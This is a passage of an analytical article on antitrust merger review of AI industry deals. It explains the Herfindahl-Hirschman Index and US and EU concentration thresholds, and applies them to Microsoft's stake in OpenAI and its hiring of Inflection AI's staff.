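# Merger Review of AI Lab Investments, Minority Stakes and Acqui-Hires: What the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index Can Detect

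## How merger review uses the concentration index

Merger control is the branch of competition law under which public authorities examine takeovers and occasionally block them. When two rivals merge, their customers have one fewer supplier to choose from, and the merged firm may be able to charge more or put less effort into its products. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission share responsibility for reviewing mergers in the United States. The European Commission reviews them in the European Union, and the Competition and Markets Authority does so in the United Kingdom.

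American and European officials have long used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) as an early screen for mergers. The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of all the firms in a market. It ranges from near 0, when a great many tiny firms compete, to 10,000, when one firm makes every sale. Officials look at the level of the index and at how much a merger would raise it.

In many of the largest AI deals, the firms involved have remained separate. Microsoft took a minority stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Google and Amazon took minority stakes in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Other large firms have hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology while the start-up continued to exist, or have tied an investment to the developer's use of the investor's chips. How much of this the index can capture depends on its formula and on when officials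 calculate it during a review.

### The two steps of a review

Legal thresholds, not the HHI, determine whether an authority may or must review a deal. In the EU, the test depends on the firms' turnover and on control, which means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company. UK law sets a lower standard, "material influence" over a company's policy. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires firms to report large acquisitions before closing, but the agencies may also challenge deals that firms did not have to report.

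Officials assess how the deal would affect competition only at the next step. US law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. In the EU, the Commission asks whether the merger would "significantly impede effective competition" (European Commission, 2026). It approves the deal without conditions if the answer is no. Otherwise, the firms may offer remedies, which are changes to the deal that preserve competition, and the Commission may prohibit the merger if the remedies are inadequate.

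Officials consider market shares and the HHI early in this assessment, but these measures are relevant to only some of the harms they look for. The fullest recent list is in the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), the draft merger guidelines it released for consultation on 30 April 2026. A merger may end head-to-head competition between two sellers of the same product. It may also end their rivalry in investment or research, remove a firm about to enter the market, entrench a dominant firm, make collusion easier, or give the merged firm access to its rivals' secrets. It may also lead to foreclosure, which means cutting rivals off from an input or from customers, or worsening their terms. The Commission sets out its HHI levels under head-to-head competition. In a deal between a chip supplier and a model developer, foreclosure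 is the more likely concern, and the change in HHI helps little in detecting it.

A deal can escape challenge because an authority examines it and finds that the index barely moves, or because the authority never gets to examine it. These cases look alike from outside, but a better index would help only with the first. Better guidelines have the same limit. The European Commission's new guidelines change how officials assess a deal once it is in front of them, but, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, they do not amend the EU Merger Regulation, which contains the control test.

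### The index and its change

A market of six firms with shares of 30, 25, 20, 12, 8 and 5 percent has an HHI of 2,158, the sum of the squared shares (900, 625, 400, 144, 64 and 25). Squaring gives large firms far more weight than small ones. The largest firm here has 30 percent of sales but accounts for over 40 percent of the index, while the smallest accounts for about 1 percent. This is why the European Commission can tolerate gaps in its data on small firms. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the "effective number of firms", here 4.6, which means the market is about as concentrated as one with between four and five firms of equal size.

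Now let two firms with shares a and b merge, and suppose that the merged firm keeps the customers of both. Its share is a + b. The index loses a² and b² and gains (a + b)², while everyone else's contribution stays the same:

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The change in HHI is therefore twice the product of the two merging firms' shares. If the firms with 12 and 8 percent merge, the change is 2 × 12 × 8 = 192, which takes the index from 2,158 to 2,350 and the effective number of firms from 4.6 to 4.3. The other firms' shares are needed only to calculate the level of the index.

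Because the change is twice the product of the two firms' shares, it depends heavily on how their combined share is split. A firm with 40 percent of a market that buys a firm with 1 percent adds 80 points. Two merging firms with 20.5 percent each have the same combined share, 41 percent, but add about 840 points. If the target has no sales in the market, b is zero and so is the change, regardless of the price or how strong a rival the target might have become. The change is also zero when the buyer and target sell in different markets.

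The formula also rests on the assumption that a merger puts both firms under common control. If a buyer takes 30 percent of a rival's equity, the calculated increase in the HHI is either the full 2ab or zero, depending on whether the analyst treats the two as one firm. Economists devised the modified HHI to account for such stakes by adding terms for partial ownership.

Officials have to define the market before they can calculate the index, and that definition can outweigh every other factor. Suppose they widen the six-firm market to include other products, all from small suppliers, whose total sales equal those of the original market. Each original firm's share halves, and the increase in the index from merging the firms with 12 and 8 percent falls from 192 to 48, so the same merger that looked worrying now looks harmless.

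The HHI is calculated from market shares, so it has the same weaknesses as they do. The Commission usually computes shares from sales, but it concedes in its draft that these are a less reliable guide in markets that are nascent, growing fast or marked by short innovation cycles, a description that fits AI models well. In such markets, officials may look at several years of data, adjust current shares for reasonably certain changes, or use forecasts. They may also find that a firm is an "important competitive force" with more influence than its share suggests.

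### The American levels

US agencies first used the HHI in merger policy in their 1982 guidelines. Those guidelines treated a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a rise of 100 points as significant, according to the US Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, the part of the current guidelines that covers concentration. The levels stayed the same through every revision until 2010, when the agencies raised them. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies would presume that a merger was likely to enhance market power only if it left the HHI above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 points. In a market between 1,500 and 2,500, a rise of more than 100 points was a reason for scrutiny but carried no presumption.

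The agencies went back to the older levels in 2023, and the 2023 guidelines remain in force. Lawyers and journalists still often quote the 200-point change as current law, which is a mistake. Today the agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if the change in HHI exceeds 100 and at least one of two further conditions holds:

- the HHI after the merger exceeds 1,800, or
- the merged firm's share exceeds 30 percent.

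Markets of equal-sized firms show how much the 2023 levels tightened the rule. Under the 2010 levels, a merger between two of five equal firms triggered the presumption because it raised the HHI from 2,000 to 2,800. A merger between two of six did not, because the HHI reached only 2,222. Under the 2023 levels, a merger between two of seven equal firms narrowly triggers the presumption, with a final HHI of 1,837, but a merger between two of eight does not.

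The 30 percent condition can apply even in unconcentrated markets. If a firm with 29 percent of sales buys a firm with 2 percent, and 69 firms with 1 percent each make the remaining sales, the merger raises the HHI by 116 to only 1,030. The agencies now presume such a deal unlawful, whereas under the 2010 guidelines the market counted as unconcentrated and the deal would ordinarily have gone through without further analysis.

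Lawyers call this rule the structural presumption. Its force comes more from the courts than from the agencies, whose guidelines do not bind judges. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a merger which gives one firm an undue share of the market and significantly raises concentration is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially" that a court must stop it unless the firms produce evidence to the contrary. The Court did not set a minimum for an undue share, but it said that 30 percent was clearly enough. The 30 percent condition therefore comes from a Supreme Court opinion that is still good law, while the agencies chose the figures of 1,800 and 100 themselves.

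Judges have nonetheless cited the agencies' figures. The US Department of Justice says courts routinely cite the guidelines and their HHI levels, and gives as examples decisions by three federal courts of appeals in 1991, 2001 and 2008. The levels at the time of those decisions were the same as today's, which helps the agencies argue that 1,800 and 100 are not new. The decisions are weaker evidence that the levels are right, because citing a figure does not test it, and the agencies themselves considered a higher one appropriate for thirteen years.

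The merging firms can rebut the presumption, but the further a deal lies above the levels, the stronger the evidence they need. The presumption helps the government because an agency that has proved the market and the shares can put the burden on the firms. Otherwise, the agency must build its case from documents, customers' testimony and economic models. The agencies would have to do this for most of the AI deals, where the change in HHI is small or zero.

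### The European levels

The Commission also publishes HHI levels, but it uses them as safe harbors. It says that a merger below these levels is unlikely to raise concern, and it presumes nothing about a merger above them. The Merger Regulation contains no presumption for or against a merger, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *CK Telecoms* in 2023, and the Commission has to show that harm to competition is more likely than not. In June 2025, the Court held in *EVH and Others v Commission* that the Commission has no duty to assess the HHI in every merger decision.

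Under the guidelines of 2004, a merger between competitors fell within the safe harbor in any of these cases:

- the HHI after the merger was below 1,000;
- it was between 1,000 and 2,000 and the change was below 250;
- it was above 2,000 and the change was below 150.

There were exceptions, among them mergers in which one party was a recent entrant or already had half the market.

EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted new guidelines on 7 December 2026 to replace both the 2004 text and a 2008 text on mergers between firms that do not compete directly. Europa Press' *Bruselas relajará en enero las reglas sobre fusiones* (2026) describes the change as a relaxation meant to help create "European champions" and says it applies to deals that firms notify from 1 January 2027. Neither report gives the concentration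 levels in the adopted text, so the levels below come from the April draft, which the Commission could have changed before adoption.

In the draft, the Commission names four market structures that may indicate a harmless merger between competitors. Any one of them is enough:

- the merging firms' combined share is below 25 percent;
- their combined share is below 50 percent and the change in HHI is below 150;
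- the HHI after the merger is below 1,000;
- the HHI after the merger is between 1,000 and 2,000 and the change is below 250.

Van Nieuwenborgh (2026), in *A New Playbook For M&A In The EU*, a commentary from the law firm Crowell & Moring, singles out two new features, the free-standing 25 percent level and the removal of the old category for markets with an HHI above 2,000. Both are smaller changes than they sound. The 25 percent level comes from recital 32 of the 2004 Merger Regulation, so firms could already cite a share below it as a sign that their merger was compatible with EU law. In markets above 2,000, a merger that changes the HHI by less than 150 still falls within the safe harbor if the combined share is under 50 percent. The deals that lose protection are those that leave one firm with half the market or more, and the 2004 guidelines already withheld the HHI safe harbor if one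 of the parties had reached 50 percent before the merger.

The change may be larger for deals between firms at different levels of a supply chain. The 2008 guidelines gave such deals their own safe harbor, up to a market share of 30 percent. The draft removes it, which Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* describes as the most notable change to the thresholds. An investor with, say, 25 to 30 percent of the cloud market would have less assurance under the draft than before.

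The Commission may open a detailed investigation of a merger inside any of the European safe harbors if the market is hard to define, or if one of the firms is a recent entrant or an important competitive force. Many AI start-ups would meet at least one of those conditions. The Commission also notes in its draft that it has found problems in mergers with moderate combined shares and has approved others with high combined shares.

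The draft has a separate safe harbor for start-ups, the "innovation shield", which does not rely on the HHI. According to Van Nieuwenborgh's summary, the Commission will generally not object when a company buys a small innovative firm with which it does not overlap. If they do overlap, the protection depends on market shares and on whether at least three comparable and independent research projects remain. Special considerations apply to gatekeepers, the large platforms that the EU regulates under its Digital Markets Act. Counting rival projects is a sensible substitute for the HHI when the target has no sales, since the purchase then leaves the index unchanged, but it requires a judgment about which projects are comparable.

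### One market under four sets of levels

The table applies the American thresholds of 2010 and 2023 and the European thresholds of 2004 and April 2026 to five possible mergers in the six-firm market. The results show how much these rules differ.

| Shares of the merging firms | Change in HHI | HHI afterwards | US 2010 | US 2023 | EU 2004 | EU draft 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 80 | 2,238 | No concern | No presumption | Safe harbor | Safe harbor |
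| 12 and 5 | 120 | 2,278 | Scrutiny | Presumed unlawful | Safe harbor | Safe harbor |
| 12 and 8 | 192 | 2,350 | Scrutiny | Presumed unlawful | Outside the HHI levels; share under 25% | Safe harbor, by share |
| 30 and 5 | 300 | 2,458 | Scrutiny | Presumed unlawful | Outside | Outside |
| 30 and 25 | 1,500 | 3,658 | Presumed unlawful | Presumed unlawful | Outside | Outside |

The four sets of thresholds largely agree on the smallest and largest mergers but differ on those in between. In the United States in 2010, the merger of the firms with 12 and 8 percent would have drawn questions but no presumption against it, because the resulting HHI of 2,350 is below 2,500 and the increase of 192 is below 200. Since 2023, the American agencies have presumed such a merger unlawful. In Europe, it falls outside the old HHI safe harbor because the increase exceeds 150 in a market above 2,000, but the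 combined share of 20 percent counts in its favor under the Merger Regulation. Under the European draft, that share alone is enough to qualify the merger for a safe harbor.

A merger of two firms whose combined share is just under 25 percent can raise the HHI by as much as 312 points, which happens when the firms are of equal size. A merger can therefore raise the index by three times the American threshold for the change and still qualify for a European safe harbor. A deal between two global AI firms in the middle rows of the table could be presumed illegal in Washington and, in effect, presumed lawful in Brussels.

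The draft is less settled on such a deal than the table suggests, because elsewhere it sets two evidence standards that both apply. If the merged firm's share is low or moderate, which includes 20 percent, the Commission relies on substantial further evidence before finding harm. If the market's HHI is above 2,000 and the merger adds more than a negligible amount to it, the Commission wants substantial evidence against harm before clearing the deal. The merger of the firms with 12 and 8 percent meets both conditions. Officials could rely on either passage, so the firms would be unwise to assume that the safe harbor guarantees clearance.

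The law firm Freshfields (2026), in its response to the Commission's consultation, objects to this link between bands of market share and the evidence the Commission expects. It argues that the link is an implied presumption, and that the guidelines should contain no presumptions of harm. The objection has some force. If a high share obliges the firms to produce substantial evidence in their own favor, the practical effect comes close to the American rule, even though the Commission still carries the legal burden of proof.

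### Why the change in the index tracks harm

It is not obvious why twice the product of two market shares should have anything to do with prices. The clearest explanation comes from the Cournot model, a textbook account of competition in which firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to produce. Write P for the price, c for a firm's cost of making one more unit, s for its market share as a fraction, and ε for the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. A firm that maximizes its profit produces up to the point where

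P − c = sP/ε

A firm with a larger share keeps a larger margin, because extra output lowers the price on everything that it already sells.

Now let firms with shares a and b merge. The price stays where it was only if the merged firm wants to produce as much as the two did apart. By the same equation, that requires a unit cost of P − (a + b)P/ε. Before the merger the average unit cost of the two firms, weighted by their output, was P − [(a² + b²)/(a + b)]P/ε. The gap between the two costs is [2ab/(a + b)]P/ε. Multiply it by the merged firm's output, and the saving that the merger must deliver to keep the price from rising is

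2ab/ε

as a fraction of all sales in the market. The change in HHI, divided by 10,000, is exactly this 2ab. So in the Cournot model the change measures how much more efficient the merged firm must become just to leave customers no worse off.

If the firms with 12 and 8 percent of the market merge and the elasticity is 1.5, the required saving is 1.28 percent of the market's sales, or 6.4 percent of the merged firm's own revenue. The result does not depend on which firms make the other 80 percent of sales or how many there are.

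Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, develop this point into a criticism of how the agencies use the index. They find theoretical and empirical grounds for screening mergers by the change in HHI alone, ignoring its level, when the concern is that the merged firm will raise prices on its own. They also argue that the 2010 thresholds, then in force, may have let through many mergers that hurt consumers. The arithmetic above shows how this could happen. Even the merger of the firms with 8 and 5 percent, which adds only 80 points and raises no concern under any of the four sets of thresholds, would have to cut costs by about 4 percent of the merged firm's revenue to hold the price steady.

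This work supports a lower threshold for the change in the HHI, which the US agencies halved from 200 to 100 in 2023. It offers less support for their decision to lower the threshold for the HHI's level from 2,500 to 1,800, because it gives no reason to treat markets at those two levels differently. The agencies defend the lower level by saying that the original thresholds better reflect the law and the risks they have seen since 2010.

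There is still a case for looking at the level of the index, because a merger can also make coordination easier. The Cournot equation describes firms that each act alone, but firms may also learn to avoid undercutting one another without any explicit agreement, and this is easier for four firms than for forty. The US Department of Justice lists coordination among the remaining competitors as one of the dangers that its concentration measures indicate. A screen for that danger has to consider the whole market. The exact threshold is much harder to derive, and neither 1,800 nor 2,500 follows from the model.

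The best argument against the 2023 levels is that they catch too much. The firm with 29 percent that buys a rival with 2 percent, in a market with 69 other sellers, has to overcome a presumption of illegality even though seventy firms are unlikely to coordinate. The required saving, at the same elasticity, is about 2.5 percent of the merged firm's revenue, less than for the merger of the firms with 8 and 5 percent, which the levels leave alone. A defender can reply that the presumption is rebuttable, and weakest for deals just over the line. That is a fair reply for deals that reach court, but it helps less when firms would rather drop a harmless deal than litigate it.

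The derivation treats products as identical, but customers may regard two AI models as near substitutes or as tools for different jobs. When products differ, two firms with modest shares can be each other's closest rivals, and 2ab then understates what customers lose. The European Commission therefore also examines internal documents and evidence of how customers switch between suppliers. The derivation also assumes that one owner decides both firms' output and keeps both firms' profits. An investor with a fifth of a developer's equity and no vote receives a fifth of its profits but has no control over its output, so 2ab does not apply to that stake.

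## Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and the test of control

Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, sells it computing capacity and holds a license to its technology. The formula for the change in HHI can treat the two companies only as one firm or as separate firms. British, European and German officials faced a similar choice before they could apply the index, because their power to review the partnership depended on how much influence Microsoft had acquired and when. None of them assessed the partnership's effect on competition.

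### The partnership since 2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that ended an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA redacted the 2021 figure, but its total of $13 billion for the three rounds implies that it was $2 billion. Microsoft has paid in stages, and by 31 March 2026 it had paid $11.8 billion of a $13 billion commitment, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

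The investment gave Microsoft few formal powers. Under the original structure, investors could earn only a set multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that went to the non-profit, which also controlled the subsidiary's management. Microsoft had only the voting rights that typically protect a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Microsoft obtained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

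Microsoft's contracts gave it more leverage than its votes did, though the two companies have since loosened many of the terms. Microsoft (2025) announced some of these changes in October 2025, and Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced more on 27 April 2026. In the table, the API is the interface other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person.

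| | 2023 agreements | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity and keeps the API | First refusal ends; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services; Microsoft keeps the API | OpenAI may offer all its products on any cloud; Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner |
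| License to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, with exceptions that include AGI | Unchanged | Runs to 2032 for models and products, including models developed after AGI | Runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
| Revenue sharing | Each company pays the other | Unchanged | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. Counting convertible interests as shares, Microsoft put its stake at 32.5 percent before OpenAI's recent funding rounds and roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, after them. The money OpenAI raised from other investors reduced Microsoft's percentage without Microsoft needing to sell anything. The stake was still about 27 percent at the end of March 2026.

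A higher figure, 49 percent, appears in older commentary, including a law firm's note on LexBlog about the German inquiry. That figure dates from when OpenAI capped its investors' returns, so it is not directly comparable with the later percentages.

The commercial relationship has meanwhile grown. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Microsoft's smaller equity share therefore does not show that the two companies have become less dependent on each other.

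### Three levels of control in UK law

UK merger law applies when two businesses "cease to be distinct", which can happen well short of a takeover. The law recognizes three levels of control:

- **Material influence:** the investor can affect the company's policy, for example by using its rights to veto proposals.
- **De facto control:** the investor can determine the company's policy, even though it lacks a controlling interest.
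- **A controlling interest:** the investor has full legal control.

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control for the first time. As the law firm Macfarlanes explains, it can also review a move from one level to the next. It cannot review an increase in influence within the same level. To be reviewable, a deal must also involve a target whose UK turnover exceeds a threshold, or two businesses that together supply more than 25 percent of some product or service. Once a merger is complete and its material facts are known, the CMA has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation.

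No fixed percentage of equity separates material influence from de facto control. The CMA considers votes and board seats, along with loans, supply contracts and other commercial ties. With AI developers, it asks whether they depend so heavily on an investor's computing capacity or distribution that the investor can steer their policy.

Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had had material influence over OpenAI, the lowest level of control, since 2019. This concession helped its case because it meant the CMA could review only a later move to de facto control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024, it made a new submission about Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The CMA blacked out most of the details.

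### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

A fight over who would run OpenAI prompted the British inquiry. On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it. Two days later, Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft publicly promised a job to anyone who wanted to come. On the evening of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

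From outside, it looked as though Microsoft might have decided who ran OpenAI, despite having no seat on its board. The CMA invited comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023 and later examined both companies' internal documents. It concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors afterwards. Microsoft heard about the proposed new board only through Altman, and its views were not decisive.

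The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but it gave weight to the petition that OpenAI's own employees and executives had organized. This distinction is reasonable, because Microsoft's job offers would have put little pressure on the board if the staff had not wanted to leave. Still, Microsoft was better placed than most employers to make such an offer, because it already had a license to much of the technology the staff had been working on.

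### Why the CMA found no change of control

The CMA examined three possible sources of control. It found strong influence in each, along with signs that OpenAI could act against Microsoft's wishes.

The first was finance and governance. Internal documents showed that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to considerably influence OpenAI's commercial policy. But OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from Microsoft and other investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and had obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from banks. The non-profit's board had also grown from four members to ten, most of them independent.

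Microsoft could also pressure OpenAI through computing capacity, which OpenAI needed to develop and sell its models and for years had to buy entirely from Microsoft. The January 2025 changes weakened this leverage by allowing OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Microsoft nevertheless kept its exclusive position on the API.

The evidence on intellectual property and commercial rights was mixed. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI later reached a deal with Apple, and it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

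On 5 March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine the company's policy. Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control, so the CMA had no merger to review.

The CMA assessed whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI at the time of the decision, and it relied particularly on recent changes to the cloud terms, which the companies made more than a year after the CMA first invited comments. The decision therefore leaves open whether Microsoft had de facto control earlier, when OpenAI still had to buy all its capacity from Microsoft. The companies may have loosened their terms partly because the CMA was watching, but OpenAI's growing need for capacity would also explain the change.

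The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, records that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March and closed on 5 March, after almost fifteen months of preliminary work. Critics suggested that government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth had affected the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Outsiders would find this hard to test because the CMA removed so much of the evidence from the published text. The remaining reasoning does support the result, since OpenAI had found other investors, suppliers and customers.

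The published decision contains no HHI calculation. The CMA did not decide whether the turnover or share-of-supply test was met, or whether the partnership harmed competition. It did say it had been concerned that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models (foreclosure) and that the two companies overlapped in models and chatbots. The HHI could have helped assess only the overlap. Suppose OpenAI had 50 percent of chatbot sales and Microsoft had 5 percent. The change in HHI would be 500 if an analyst treated them as one firm and zero if the analyst treated them as separate. A finding of "high" material influence does not establish which number to use.

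### The EU and German tests

The EU has no equivalent of the material influence test. Its merger rules apply only when someone acquires lasting decisive influence over a company, through contracts or shares. An investor that can sway a company but not decide its strategy falls outside the rules, however large its investment.

The European Commission said in January 2024 that it was looking at the partnership. In April, Stolton (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover*, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission had decided against a formal investigation because the deal fell short of a takeover and Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. The report mentions no concentration figure, and the Commission would not have needed one to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

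German law goes further than EU law because it also covers acquiring a competitively significant influence that falls short of control. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2023), dated its decision 23 September 2023 and published a summary on 15 November, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. It therefore reached its conclusion before the events that prompted the British inquiry.

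The Bundeskartellamt believed that Microsoft had secured its influence early, starting with its 2019 investment, when OpenAI lacked the substantial operations in Germany that would have made the deal notifiable. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous by 2023, but the authority still found no duty to notify the partnership and ended its examination without calculating an HHI. It added that it would have to look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

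### Influence that grows in small steps

These decisions support a common criticism of merger control, that an investor can gain influence gradually without ever triggering a review. The CMA had three opportunities to examine the partnership. In 2019, it saw no reason to investigate because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft sent it a briefing note in February 2023, after the $10 billion investment, but the CMA took no action because Microsoft had probably gained material influence in 2019. The deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed by the time of the CMA's inquiry after Altman's return.

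The reviewable event came in 2019, before OpenAI had a business to assess. OpenAI had no UK sales then, so its market share and the change in HHI were both zero. By 2023, it had customers and the calculation could have produced a large change in HHI, but there was no longer a change of control under UK law for the CMA to examine. A better index would not have solved this problem, nor would a lower threshold for influence, since the UK's is already low.

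The authorities respond that they can act if an investor reaches a higher level of control, and that they look at commercial reality as well as contracts. The Altman inquiry shows that the CMA is willing to do this even when no shares change hands. The CMA also stressed that a lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". Other parts of competition law, such as the rules against abuse of a dominant position, still apply.

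This answers only part of the criticism. The CMA says that material influence covers a spectrum, from relatively low to relatively high, and an investor can move from one end to the other without a review. Microsoft may have done so between 2019 and 2023. But a rule that reopened the case whenever the terms changed would make it hard for investors to commit billions of dollars. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. Under such a rule, each revision could have restarted a merger inquiry, even though many of the changes gave OpenAI more freedom.

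### Shared directors and the position in the United States

US law can also apply when an investor lacks control. Section 8 of the Clayton Act prohibits interlocking directorates, in which one person serves as a director or officer of two competing corporations, to prevent competitors from coordinating their decisions or exchanging sensitive information. A plaintiff does not have to show that the arrangement caused harm, and neither the size of the investor's stake nor the change in HHI matters.

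Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, invoked this ban in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He alleged that Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards from March 2017 to March 2023, and that Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, was a non-voting member of OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. OpenAI replied that the claims were moot because both had left, as The Star's *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025) reported.

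The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rejected that defense in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed on 10 January. They argued that a resignation does not by itself end a claim, because the company might break the same law again and may still hold sensitive information obtained through the shared director. They also argued that observers are not exempt. The agencies took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true. Two Republican FTC members, Ferguson and Holyoak, concurred in the filing but had doubts about a separate argument based on the FTC Act.

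The ban has exceptions based on competing sales, meaning a company's sales of products that compete with the other company's. It does not apply if either company's competing sales are below 2 percent of its total sales or below a dollar threshold, which was $4,855,900 when the agencies filed. It also does not apply if competing sales are below 4 percent of total sales at both companies. Very large firms benefit from the percentage tests. Microsoft's revenue in its 2024 financial year was about $245 billion, so it could sell just under $4.9 billion of competing AI services and still qualify for an exception. OpenAI's entire 2024 revenue was about $3.5 billion.

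Section 8 also does little about other forms of influence. In December 2024, the Department of Justice announced that the Chinese technology company Tencent, an investor in the game developer Epic Games, had removed two directors from Epic's board and given up its right to appoint directors or observers on its own. A similar remedy at OpenAI would protect the board's discussions, but it would have little to remove because Microsoft had already given up its observer seat in July 2024. It would also leave Microsoft's shares, cloud contracts and license in place.

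Musk's lawsuit has not produced a ruling against the partnership. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury found Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims then on trial. In July, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider his separate antitrust claims, although the judge had expressed skepticism.

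There is no public sign of a US merger case against the partnership. The FTC's (2025) staff report on large cloud companies' investments in AI developers was a study, not a merger review. In January 2025, the agency was also investigating Microsoft's conduct more broadly, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Gains Antitrust Watchdog Support in OpenAI Battle*. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed a new investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but that investigation concerns the dangers their technology may pose to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

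## Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, the start-up known for the chatbot Pi. Most of Inflection's staff followed them, and Microsoft paid for a license to the technology they had built. It did not buy the company, which carried on under a new chief executive. The British, German and EU authorities all concluded that this was a merger in substance, but only the British authority assessed its effect on competition.

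### The terms of the deal

Mustafa Suleyman, who had run Inflection, became head of a new division called Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024) that the division would work on the Copilot assistant and Microsoft's other consumer AI products.

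Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million and hired most of its 70 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). A second Bloomberg report, *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, splits the sum into $620 million for the license and about $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Inflection used the license fee to pay some of its investors 1.5 times what they had put in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024). For those investors, the deal worked much like a sale of the company.

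The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the decision that ended the British review, gives the fullest account of the other terms, although the CMA removed the prices. The license was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using its technology and license it to others. US premerger notification generally does not cover such licenses. Microsoft also enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection, gained access to computing clusters, and lent some of the departed engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

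Inflection kept Pi, its users and its intellectual property. In *The new Inflection* (2024), the company said it would focus on tailoring AI models for businesses under a new chief executive, Sean White. Five months later, it capped how many messages free users could send Pi. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) reported that White was still pursuing business customers, but by 2026 Inflection was again describing its work as AI for people's everyday lives.

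### Why a team counted as an enterprise

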